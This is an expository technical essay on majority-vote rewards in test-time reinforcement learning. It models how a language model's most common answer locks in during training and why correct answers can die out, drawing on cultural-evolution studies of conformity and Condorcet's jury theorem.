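Suppose that each sample has a 60% chance of giving the correct answer on seven questions out of ten and a 40% chance on the other three. The share of wrong labels falls from 46% with one vote to 32% with 63, but no number of votes can bring it below 30%. Efferson and colleagues similarly describe human conformity as strengthening whatever bias people already have, good or bad, especially in larger groups.

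Wang, Wang and colleagues also varied the vote size in training, adapting a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to the 83 problems of the AMC benchmark with 16, 32 or 64 responses per problem. With more responses, label accuracy fluctuated less from step to step and test accuracy improved more steadily. For two answers and the copying update, these vote sizes correspond to exponents of 3.14, 4.48 and 6.36.

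The result fits the predicted fall in sampling error, but it does not test the exponents, which would require tracking individual answer frequencies from many starting points. Wang, Wang and colleagues also use a different training method from TTRL's. Their method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. Their standard settings also choose the winning answer by adding up a score for each response instead of counting votes, so the winner need not follow V_k.

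A noisier vote can sometimes be an advantage. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reports simulations of conformists who search for good solutions to a complex problem and look at either small or large samples of other people. Those who sampled only three people got the best long-run results, because their noisier information led them to explore more and gave rare but superior solutions time to spread. However, these individuals could find out for themselves that a solution was better. A model trained only on a majority reward gets no such feedback, so extra noise would delay the loss of a rare correct answer but would not train the model to favor it.

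### Conformity measured in people

Experiments with people usually measure how a choice depends on what the participant has seen. V_k instead gives the probability of a choice as a function of the frequencies in the whole population, averaged over random samples. For a learner who always follows the observed majority, the experimental curve jumps at one half, while V_k is a smooth S. Experimental estimates therefore need to be converted before they go into the table, and some cannot be converted.

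Efferson and colleagues had 70 students in Zurich choose repeatedly between a red and a blue technology. Payoffs were random and averaged about 38 for the better technology and 30 for the other. Some participants learned their own payoff after each choice. The others, the social learners, saw only how many of the first group had chosen each colour, which let the researchers isolate the response to popularity. Some social learners behaved as the conformist model predicts, and the rest, whom the researchers call mavericks, did not respond to popularity at all. An average exponent for the whole group would hide this split. A tendency to conform raised earnings considerably.

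Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, asked participants to pick the longest of several lines, showed them what the others in their group had chosen and let them answer again. The groups had 5 to 11 members, and the main analysis covers 74 people. The researchers fitted a logistic curve for the probability of choosing an option that a share x of the others had chosen:

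1 / (1 + exp(−α(x − c)))

Here α measures steepness, and c is the share at which the probability reaches 50%. They counted an α of 5 or more as conformist.

With two lines, α was about 7 and c was 0.75, so a participant who saw 80% of the others choose a line had a 59% chance of choosing it. The response is steep, but 59% is below the 80% that plain copying would give. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that c was high because the participants had already judged the lines for themselves. An exponent curve cannot represent this result because it always passes through 50% when the options are equally popular.

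In a second experiment, the researchers used only two lines and fixed c at 0.5. The most common α among participants was close to 10. A logistic curve has a slope of α/4 at its midpoint, so an α of 10 gives a slope of 2.5, close to the 2.46 of a nine-response vote. The comparison is rough because the fit excludes cases where a participant chose the same option before and after seeing the others. By the researchers' criterion, between 85% and 91% of participants were conformist, depending on how they treated the random answers they had mixed into the social information.

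People also responded to the number of others they saw. In the two-line experiment, each additional group member multiplied the odds of switching to the majority by 1.28, even when the majority's percentage was the same. In the experiment with two to six lines, group size had no clear effect. A majority vote works differently. It always follows the observed majority, and its response curve becomes steeper with k only because larger samples misrepresent the population less often.

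The number of options had a stronger effect. As it rose from two to six, α rose from about 7 to 17 and c fell from 0.75 to 0.35. Under a three-response vote, a small lead among otherwise equally likely answers grows by half with two answers but only by a sixth with six. The measures differ, but a fixed vote size clearly does not reproduce the sharper response people showed when they had more options.

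Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, used a measure that is easier to convert. In their social experiment, 200 participants played a farming game in groups of four, choosing among four crops for 100 rounds. Every five rounds, two groups from regions with different best crops swapped one member. The best crops could also change every 25 rounds. Participants relied on social information more after moving than after a change in their own environment. This reliance fell quickly over the following rounds, but the remaining social learning was still conformist.

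Their model separates how much weight people give to social information from how strongly they favour the majority within it. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* presents the same distinction for two options. The conformity part has an exponent f applied to the number of group members who chose each option:

probability of option i = n(i)^f / [sum of n(m)^f over all options m]

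This f differs from the a in the table because it applies to an observed sample. If a participant sees three other people split two to one, the probability of following the two is 2^f/(2^f + 1). Setting this equal to 2/3 + D/3 gives

D = 3 × 2^f/(2^f + 1) − 2

An f of 2 therefore corresponds to D = 0.4 and to a population exponent a of only 1.2. However large f is, a cannot exceed 1.5, the value for a three-response vote, because a small sample often fails to show which option is more common in the population. The conversion assumes that role models are chosen at random and leaves out the participants' own experience and their preference for more experienced group members.

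Strong conformity also seems to depend on the setting. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited zoo visitors to answer questions by writing or drawing on cards and varied the mix of cards already on display. Visitors followed the existing mix weakly or roughly in proportion, not disproportionately enough to make a majority grow. This behavior would correspond to an exponent of about 1 or less, while a majority vote of three or more samples has an exponent of at least 1.5 under the copying update.

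## Chance outcomes when two answers are nearly tied

The equations for average change predict that an answer at 52% always beats one at 48%, but each training step depends on a single group of responses. If eight responses vote and a coin toss settles ties, the 48% answer wins the vote about 46% of the time, and most of those wins narrow the gap. Several such wins early in training can push that answer above 50%, and from then on the average change favours it.

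### Luck in small populations

*Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* points out that cultural evolution often takes place in small populations. Chance can decide near ties in these populations too. Denton and colleagues assume an infinitely large population when they find that the most common variant always wins and that exact ties persist.

In *Model 5*, when a population of 1,000 full conformists starts with one variant at about 50%, that variant takes over in some runs and the other variant does in the rest. The average across runs stays near 50%, as it does when learners copy without bias, so it doesn't show this split. When the variant starts at 55%, it takes over in most or all runs.

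The conformist cubic gives a rough estimate of how often a variant that starts at 55% loses. Full conformity multiplies a small lead by 1.5 in each generation, while chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), or 1.6 percentage points for N = 1,000 learners. Early errors are amplified over more generations than late ones, so we divide each error by the growth that came before it. The combined error, including that of the initial draw, then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The five-point lead is 2.4 times as large, so the variant loses about 1% of the time. With 100 learners, it loses about 23% of the time.

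Chance has more influence when conformity is weaker, because the pull toward the majority shrinks while each generation's sampling error stays the same size. At D = 0.1, the variant that starts at 55% loses about 17% of the time in a population of 1,000.

### The lock-in law

Hwang and colleagues derived the corresponding probability for majority rewards. They count a question as locked into the first answer to reach a probability of 95%. This threshold is reasonable, since none of the 1,792 decided questions in their longer training runs later switched answers.

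Their law first assumes that each answer has its own logit. For small steps, the runner-up wins with probability

Q(z₀ / (σ√η))

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The starting gap z₀ is the leader's logit minus the runner-up's, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For answers at 52% and 48%, it is 0.08. The step size η is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly an update moves this gap. The noise constant σ measures how much luck the votes contribute over the whole contest.

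With two answers, σ follows from the same reasoning as for the population. Suppose each vote uses eight responses and training subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A 4–4 tie then moves the gap by 0.5η in a random direction, a 5–3 vote moves it by 0.47η, and a 7–1 vote moves it by only 0.22η. The closest votes therefore move the gap most, although they provide the least evidence about which answer is more common.

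Near the tie, the average change in a gap z is ηrz, with r = 105/256, and the variance of one step is η²v, with v = 203/1024. A gap grows by a factor of 1 + ηr per step, so we divide the error at each step by the growth up to that point. The variances add up to

η²v × [1/(1 + ηr)² + 1/(1 + ηr)⁴ + ...] ≈ ηv/(2r)

The square root of this is σ√η, where σ = √(v/2r), or about 0.49. The runner-up wins if the accumulated luck in its favour exceeds the starting gap. This luck is approximately normally distributed because it is the sum of many small errors.

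The table applies the law to two answers and eight votes. It shows how often the answer that starts behind wins.

| Leader's starting share | η = 0.02 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 28% | 40% | 44% |
| 52% | 12% | 30% | 38% |
| 55% | 0.2% | 10% | 23% |
| 60% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 7% |

The theorem covers steps that shrink toward zero, but Hwang and colleagues also computed exact probabilities for larger steps in the two-answer case. When the law gives 15.9%, the exact probability is 15.7% at a step size of η = 0.1 and 14.3% at η = 1.

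The main illustration is a ten-option question with two close leaders, eight samples per step and η = 0.02. The second-place answer at the start wins 30% of runs. With only two answers, it would have the same chance if the starting split were about 50.9% to 49.1%.

The winning answer is decided early. In the two-answer case at η = 0.02, half of the total variance comes from the first 42 steps and 90% from the first 140. In 90% of simulated runs of the ten-option example, the leading answer changed for the last time long before the median run locked in.

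### Step size, vote size and additional rivals

The learning rate η takes the place of the conformity coefficient D in the replicator equation, but lowering it has the opposite effect on chance. Lowering D weakens only the pull toward the majority, so chance matters more. Lowering η also shrinks the random part of each step, and because training then takes more steps, more of the luck cancels out. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the chance that an answer starting at 48% wins from 30% to 5%. With eight votes and η = 0.1, an answer needs about the same lead to overcome bad luck as it would in a population of about 300 full conformists.

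More votes also reduce the noise, but slowly. Extending the two-answer calculation gives a σ of 0.67 for three votes, 0.49 for eight and 0.28 for 64. At η = 0.1, going from eight votes to 64 lowers the 48% answer's chance from 30% to 18%. Keeping eight votes and dividing the learning rate by four would lower that chance slightly more.

Although chance strongly affects which answer wins, the majority reward favors the leading answer more than unbiased copying does. In a finite population of unbiased copiers, a variant's chance of taking over equals its frequency, so a variant at 52% wins 52% of the time. Under the majority reward, it wins 70% of the time at η = 0.1 and 88% at η = 0.02.

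If several answers are close, each one's luck is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the answer with the highest sum of starting logit and luck wins. Hwang and colleagues simulated this with eight votes and η = 0.03. Three answers started at about 26%, 25% and 24%, and five others shared the rest. Over 120,000 runs, the three leaders won 63%, 27% and 10% of the time, as the law predicts. A lead of one percentage point therefore made the first answer more than twice as likely to win as the second.

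Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, studied this kind of contest using two bins, where the fuller bin is more likely to receive the next ball. If the feedback is strong enough, one bin eventually takes a permanent lead. When both bins start with about t balls, a head start proportional to √t still leaves either bin a real chance of winning. For bins with about 10,000 balls each, this is a head start in the hundreds or less.

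### Why the boundary moves away from the tie

In a real network, the same parameters produce all the logits, so an update that lowers option C's logit also changes the logits of A and B. Hwang and colleagues measure these side effects with a matrix called the kernel. Its entry for two answers shows how much an update to one answer's logit changes the other's.

Suppose A and B are tied and C is well behind. C keeps losing votes, so training keeps lowering its logit. If A's logit depends more than B's on the parameters that determine C's, A falls along with C and B takes the lead. Both leaders also gain at C's expense, and the one whose logit responds more strongly to its own update gains more. Hwang and colleagues call the resulting shift in the gap between A and B "spillover". Spillover requires at least one trailing answer, so with only two options the dividing point stays at 50%.

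In a worked example with three answers, C starts at 20%. The boundary between A winning and B winning lies at a gap of 0.084, or about 41.7% for A and 38.3% for B. If A starts at 41% and B at 39%, the average flow takes the model to B even without chance, although A is the most common answer. With η = 0.01, the formula gives B a 96% chance of winning from an exact tie.

The formula adds a shift B* to the starting gap:

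Q((z₀ + B*) / (σ*√η))

Here B* is the total spillover along the path on which the two leading answers stay tied, with later contributions discounted as before, and σ* is the noise constant for the network's kernel. A negative B* helps the runner-up. The formula depends only on the starting logits, the kernel, the step size and the number of votes, so one can compute it before training.

Lowering the learning rate η shrinks the noise with √η but leaves B* unchanged, so the boundary stays displaced and the result depends more on which side of it the model starts. Smaller steps make the winner easier to predict, but they don't make a narrow leader on the wrong side of the boundary more likely to win.

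Boyd and Richerson's model has no equivalent of spillover. It treats the variants alike, which keeps the boundary at the tie. Spillover favours one particular answer near the tie, as a small content bias would, but it comes from the network's parameters and is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

Even an answer that starts in third place can win. In another constructed example, four answers start at 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%, and lowering the fourth answer's logit raises the third's. The third answer wins 90% of simulated runs.

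### Forecasts made before training

Hwang and colleagues tested these ideas on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, and chose 500 ten-option questions for each model. The prompt ended just before the answer letter, so the policy was a single softmax over ten letters. Each run trained the model on one question until a letter reached 95% probability or the run hit a step limit. Training changed only the LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay fixed.

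Before each run, the researchers measured the kernel and simulated the training 2,000 times with the kernel held at its starting value. They forecast the leading answer's chance of winning as the share of simulations it won. They saved the forecasts and a hash of each file, then checked after training that the files had not changed.

A logistic regression served as a comparison, predicting whether the leader wins from the starting gap, the largest probability and the overall spread of the answers. It had an advantage over the simulation, which used no outcomes, because it was fitted to the outcomes of the tested runs, using half of the questions to predict the other half.

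They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the leader won, 0 if it lost). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

| Model | Runs scored | Simulation | Refitted logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

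For the two smaller models, these runs used different learning rates or vote sizes from the first setting. The scores cover only runs in which the simulation gave the leader between a 1% and a 99% chance of losing, and the researchers also chose the questions to cover a range of starting gaps. The table therefore shows how well contested questions can be forecast, but gives little information about how many questions in an ordinary dataset are contested.

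The law without spillover performed badly. On runs in which the two leaders should stay ahead of the other letters, it scored 0.243 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.172 for the larger one and 0.269 for Llama, which is worse than always predicting 50%. The formula with spillover scored 0.146, 0.118 and 0.141 on the same runs, close to the full simulation.

To fit the smaller Qwen model's outcomes, the simpler law needs steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones, depending on the vote size. Hwang and colleagues explain that spillover helps the leader on some questions and the runner-up on others. The simpler law leaves out spillover, so it has to treat this variation as extra luck. It also can never favour the runner-up, which the network often does.

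The researchers first planned to test only the simpler law. After it failed in the first setting, they added tests of the simulation before training any of the other settings. They added the spillover formula later still, but fixed its code before comparing it with any outcomes. The evidence for the simulation therefore comes from forecasts on new settings, and the formula's success is somewhat weaker evidence.

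The runs also support the prediction that adding votes reduces upsets only slowly. On questions where the smaller Qwen model's leading answer was wrong and its runner-up was right, the runner-up won 19.2% of runs with four votes, 15.0% with eight, 14.7% with 16 and 11.8% with 32. The simulation had predicted 18.5%, 15.3%, 13.2% and 11.1%.

A check before training flagged between 0.5% and 14% of the scored runs, depending on the model and optimiser, because a trailing letter seemed likely to overtake the two leaders. For the smaller Qwen model, a third letter won 61% of the flagged runs with three or more close letters, and the simulation had predicted 60%. These questions need the simulation because a formula for two leaders cannot predict a win by a third letter.

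### Where the forecasts are less reliable

The forecast probabilities rank the questions well, but their calibration varies between models. A calibration slope of 1 means that the forecasts are neither too extreme nor too moderate. The slope was 0.84 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.80 for Llama, so their forecasts were somewhat too extreme. It was 1.56 for the larger Qwen model, whose forecasts were too moderate. Hwang and colleagues had hoped to show that the slope was between 0.8 and 1.25, but could not establish this for any of the three models.

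The simulation also predicts which answer wins more accurately than it predicts when a question locks in. Questions typically locked in sooner than predicted, after about half the expected number of steps for Llama, because the kernel grew late in training. The winner was usually settled by then. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, carries momentum over from earlier updates. The leading answer won 2.3 percentage points less often with momentum than without it, although the model predicts no difference.

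The experiments used neither clipping nor a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the law and its constants may not hold for training that uses either. Every answer was a single token, whereas in most uses of majority rewards the model writes out long reasoning before answering.

Longer answers show a similar sequence. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems with 64 votes per problem and tracked the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate peaked early, then fell sharply as the votes settled. Problems that had settled on a wrong answer rarely switched to the correct one.

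This fits an early contest followed by lock-in, but it does not test the law. The winner of a vote can change between steps even if the model's probabilities stay the same. A falling flip rate therefore shows that one answer has taken a clear lead, but not how often the initial runner-up won.

### When the most common answer wins

To win reliably, a common answer needs a clear lead over the runner-up. With eight votes, η = 0.1 and no spillover, it must start about 1.3 times as common as the runner-up to win 95% of the time. Among the scored runs, the median spillover was 0.73 times the noise for the smaller Qwen model, 1.12 times for Llama and 0.22 times for the larger Qwen model. If spillover of that size works against the leader, the required ratio rises to roughly 1.45 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.5 for Llama. The lower spillover in the larger Qwen model is encouraging, but one model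 in one setting is not enough to establish that spillover declines with size.

How often chance decides the top answer depends on the questions. When Wang, Wang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each AMC problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the answers were nearly unanimous on some problems and scattered over many values on others. Chance should rarely change the top answer when responses are nearly unanimous. It can do so more easily when they are scattered, although the top answer's share alone does not show how close the second answer is.

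Hwang and colleagues trained on one group of MMLU-Pro questions both individually and in sets. In the single-question runs, the answer that was most common at the start won 83% of the time. The most common answer therefore usually wins, but not always. It wins reliably when its lead is large compared with both the noise and the spillover. Close to a tie, the starting frequencies alone are not enough to predict the winner, and with three or more answers even the average change can favour an answer that starts behind.

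## When the surviving answer is the correct one

A majority reward depends only on agreement among responses, so it rewards a common wrong answer as much as a common right one. If a model trained on each question separately, the answer that was most common at the start would usually come to dominate. The model's final accuracy would then depend on how many questions had the correct answer as the most common one at the start.

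### Accuracy before and after training

Let c(q) be the probability that one sampled response to question q is correct. Over N questions, the accuracy at the start is

[sum of c(q) over all questions] / N

Training takes each question to fixation. If the correct answer is the plurality answer at the start, c(q) ends at 1, and otherwise it ends at 0. The final accuracy is therefore

[number of questions whose plurality answer is correct at the start] / N

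This prediction follows from the published convergence results, but the derivation is new here. It ignores upsets near a tie and spillover between answers.

Anyone with an answer key can estimate the predicted value before training by having the untrained model vote on each question. This score, usually called maj@n, is the share of questions on which a vote among n responses gives the correct answer. The estimate is less certain for questions where no answer has a clear lead. With five possible answers and 64 votes, a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives the model's most likely answer at least about a 98% chance of winning the vote if it leads by 40 percentage points, but guarantees nothing if it leads by 15.

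The table applies the prediction to ten invented questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Most common wrong answer | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 25% | 100% |
| 6 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| 7 | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 45% | 0% |
| 9 | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 35% | 0% |
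| Average | 46% | | 60% |

Average accuracy rises by 14 points, although accuracy on four questions falls to zero. Question 6 gains the most because its wrong responses are spread over many answers. Question 7 starts with higher accuracy than question 6 but falls to zero because most of its wrong responses give the same answer.

Training also made the responses less varied, which the average does not show. Before training, a set of 64 responses to question 10 had a 96% chance of including the correct answer, and the chance was higher for the other nine questions. After training, the model would never answer questions 7 to 10 correctly, however many responses it generated. A developer who planned to pick out good answers with a separate checker would have been better off with the model as it was before this training.

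Average accuracy can also fall. If every question had two possible answers and the model gave the correct one 45% of the time, training would reduce its accuracy to zero.

### Why following the majority often works

The classic argument for trusting majorities is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two alternatives, and each member has the same probability, above one half, of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then increases as the group grows through odd sizes, and it approaches 1.

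In Condorcet's jury theorem, if n jurors are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability V_n(p), which is also the formula for the conformist curve under the copying update. The theorem implies that if most people have the worse of two behaviours, consulting more role models makes a learner who follows the majority more likely to acquire it.

Conformity is therefore useful if something else keeps most people right. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations to test how much of this help conformity needs. Each population was divided into two to five groups, and each group's environment determined which of two behaviours was better and sometimes switched. In each generation people copied others or learned for themselves, some moved to another group, and those with the worse behaviour were less likely to survive. Genes controlled how much people relied on copying and how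 conformist their copying was, which was measured by the coefficient D for three role models. Each run started with almost everyone learning only for themselves and lasted 300,000 generations.

In the runs that varied the quality of individual learning, D evolved above 0.9 when people learning alone would be right between about 62% and 95% of the time. Conformity weakened when individual learning was closer to guessing, because the most common behaviour was hardly a better guide than one random person's. It also weakened when individual learning was almost perfect. Strong conformity also required some movement between groups, because newcomers could find the right local behaviour by following the majority. In a closed group, most people already had the right behaviour, so copying anyone worked nearly as well.

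In these simulations, individual learning and selection kept bringing in new information about which behaviour was better. In a simplified version, half of each generation learns alone and is right 84% of the time, while the other half follows the majority of three role models. Just after the environment switches, only 5% of people have the newly better behaviour. Their share rises to 42% in the next generation, then to 61% and 75%, and levels off at about 91%, which is higher than the 84% accuracy of the individual learners. If everybody copied instead, the 5% would fall to 0.7% in one generation and then disappear.

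A model trained only on a majority reward resembles the population in which everybody copies, because the votes add no new information about which answer is correct.

### Many responses from one source

Responses sampled from one model all come from the same parameters, so they may not satisfy the jury theorem's independence condition, even though the model generates each one without access to the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence or ways of thinking.

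Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, adapt Condorcet's jury theorem to jurors who share the same evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, every juror sees the same misleading evidence, and a larger jury is only more certain to convict. In their model, each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' interpretations are independent given the evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority matches the ideal interpretation approaches 1, but the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

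For a language model, the shared evidence is the question and everything the model learned before the vote, and the plurality answer takes the place of the ideal interpretation. The chance that the evidence is not misleading then becomes the share of questions whose plurality answer is correct, which is the accuracy prediction again. The match is imperfect in one respect, because a model's most common answer may not be the best answer its knowledge could support, as an ideal observer's would be.

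*Odds Law* (2026) contains a formula for how much shared causes reduce the value of extra voters. If the correlation between any two voters is γ, then n voters are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

independent ones, in the sense that the share of correct votes varies by the same amount. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. In the ten-question example, two responses to a randomly chosen question have a correlation of about 0.3, because some questions are much easier for the model than others. By this measure, 64 responses are worth about three independent voters.

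Majorities can still be useful when votes have shared causes. The encyclopedia entry discusses a weaker condition than Condorcet's. Voters can be unreliable on some questions, as long as they are 55% accurate at least as often as they are 45% accurate, and likewise for every other distance from one half. With two possible answers, this condition also ensures that separate training does not lower average accuracy. Accuracy rises 45 points on questions that start at 55% and falls 45 points on those that start at 45%, so the gains at least cancel the losses.

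Researchers who study conformity in animals face the related problem of whether to count individuals or performances of a behaviour. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, describe a group in which two individuals perform behaviour A 25 times each and three perform behaviour B ten times each. An observer who counts individuals sees a majority for B, but one who counts performances sees a majority for A, by 50 to 30. TTRL's 64 responses are all performances by one individual, the model, so a count of individuals would give it a single vote.

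The two ways of counting can send a population in opposite directions. If a share p of individuals perform A, and each does so r times as often as others perform B, then A makes up

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

of all performances. With p at 26% and r at 3, this is 51%. Conformists who count performances will then all end up with A, and those who count individuals will all end up with B.

The formula also applies to votes within one model if some answers are more likely than others to go uncounted. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts would reach the correct answer if there were no length limit, but half of these are cut off before stating it. The other 40% all finish with the same wrong answer. If the vote ignores unfinished responses, r is 0.5 and the correct answer receives only 43% of the votes. It would need more than two thirds of the attempts to win.

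### TTRL's results

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the problems of one benchmark at a time and then measured how often a single response was correct. Besides mathematics problems, they used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of their models before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
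| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Large gains are consistent with the prediction when wrong answers are scattered. The small changes on GPQA are also consistent with it, since wrong responses to multiple-choice questions can spread over only a few options.

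A stronger result contradicts the prediction. Zuo and colleagues report that after training, single responses were correct more often than the starting model's majority vote had been. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* quotes the vote figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where maj@64 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training on one question had not affected the others, single-response accuracy should have stopped at about 66%, but it reached 83.4%.

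Chance cannot explain a gap of this size. The starting model's vote was wrong on 168 of the 500 problems. Even if the trained model answered the other 332 perfectly, its accuracy on these 168 must have averaged at least 51%. Chance can move a correct runner-up ahead of a wrong answer that leads narrowly, but it would have to do so on about half of these problems and never overturn a correct leader.

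Zuo and colleagues point out that the model keeps voting as it improves, so its labels improve too, but this does not explain how the first wrong majorities turn into right ones. They also describe a "lucky hit", in which a wrong label still gives a reward of 0 to every wrong response that differs from it, as an answer key would. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were.

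The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The model initially answered correctly about 13% of the time, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Rewards that happen to be right when the winning answer is wrong also do not help the correct answer to that question. Suppose 17% of responses give the winning wrong answer, 10% give the correct one, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. Then 73% of the rewards are right, but the correct responses also receive 0, and training makes them less likely.

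A better explanation is that training on some questions improves the answers to others. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its accuracy also rose on the others. In the separate-question model, answers to questions outside the training set would never change.

Part of what carries over may be the habit of finishing an answer within the token limit. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those at the middle level, which suggests that many of its failures had little to do with mathematical difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of these problems. A model that learns to state its answer before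 it reaches the limit will do better on almost any question, including those where its first vote was wrong.

### How wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measures this exchange between questions directly. It trains Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with majority rewards and once with true labels. Both runs use the same 256 questions at each step and 16 responses per question. The paper also compares the gradients, the directions in which each reward pushes the model's parameters, for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

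A question's own gradient had very little effect on its answers. With 64 to 128 questions per step, it accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in a question's output on the Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% on a Llama model with 64 questions. Nearly all of the change came from the other questions. The conformist equation for a single question therefore describes less than 1% of the change in that question's output in one such step.

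This gives the model a chance to learn the correct answer even when the majority answer is wrong. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update from majority rewards still pushed the model toward the correct answer on 82% of them.

Errors from wrong majority votes partly cancel across questions, because each one pushes the parameters in a direction specific to its question. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times a single push, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Gradients from true labels share a direction across questions, but the errors of majority votes showed no more common direction than random rewards did. The useful part of the update therefore grows faster than the errors as the batch gets larger.

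The paper tests this explanation by corrupting true labels in two ways. For each version, it estimates the cosine between the average update and the average true-label update, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that long correct responses counted as wrong and short incorrect ones as right, reduced it to 0.29. With 31% flipped by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true-label update. Majority rewards, 7.5% of which were wrong, also had a cosine of about 1. The update's direction therefore depends more on whether the errors share a pattern than on how many there are.

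The benefit extended to problems the model had not trained on. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 started with a wrong majority. After 20 steps of training with majority rewards on a different problem set, 13 of these had a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the initially correct majorities became wrong.

True labels still worked better than majority rewards. On all of MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. The gap in single-response accuracy was much smaller, with gains of 23.7 points from majority rewards and 26.2 from true labels. Majority rewards improved the vote only slightly. They mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting, as the conformist account predicts.

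Wrong majorities also grew stronger on the training questions. At the start, the share of responses that agreed with the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This gap widened to 15 points with majority rewards and stayed at 9 to 10 points with rewards based on true labels. Useful updates from other questions therefore did not cancel the conformist effect.

### Correct answers that die out

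Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems from several benchmarks through training and judged TTRL much less favourably. The model reliably solved 44.5% of the problems throughout training. It got substantially worse at another 21.6% and newly learned only 0.7%. They conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model already knew, and that the average hides the damage.

The comparison between 21.6% and 0.7% depends heavily on how "learned" and "degraded" are defined. A problem counts as learned only if its accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%. It counts as degraded if it starts at 50% or more and loses over 20 points. A problem that climbs from 30% to 100% is neither, and is labelled "marginal stable". None of the ten invented questions would count as learned under these rules, although their average accuracy rises by 14 points and one of them gains 70.

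The degraded problems are still a serious difficulty for the separate-question prediction. If at least half of the responses are correct at the start, the correct answer is almost certainly in the lead and should take over. Yet 13.8% of the MATH-500 problems were degraded in the run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on other questions can evidently undo a correct majority as well as correct a wrong one. With Qwen3-4B, only 0.8% of the problems were degraded.

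For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reported share of degraded problems on MATH-500 is 53.8%, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the model's overall results. Degraded problems lost an average of 63 points, and only 2.8% of problems stayed reliably correct. Given these figures and the category limits, average accuracy after training could have been at most about 45%, but the reported accuracy is 52.1%, up from 43.9% before training. The Qwen results are therefore safer evidence of how common the damage is.

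Among the Llama model's MATH-500 problems that ended up degraded or were wrong throughout, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. While the winning answers were still changing often, 41.1% of the sampled responses were correct, compared with 3.3% after the votes had settled. Lin and colleagues call the early period the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems.

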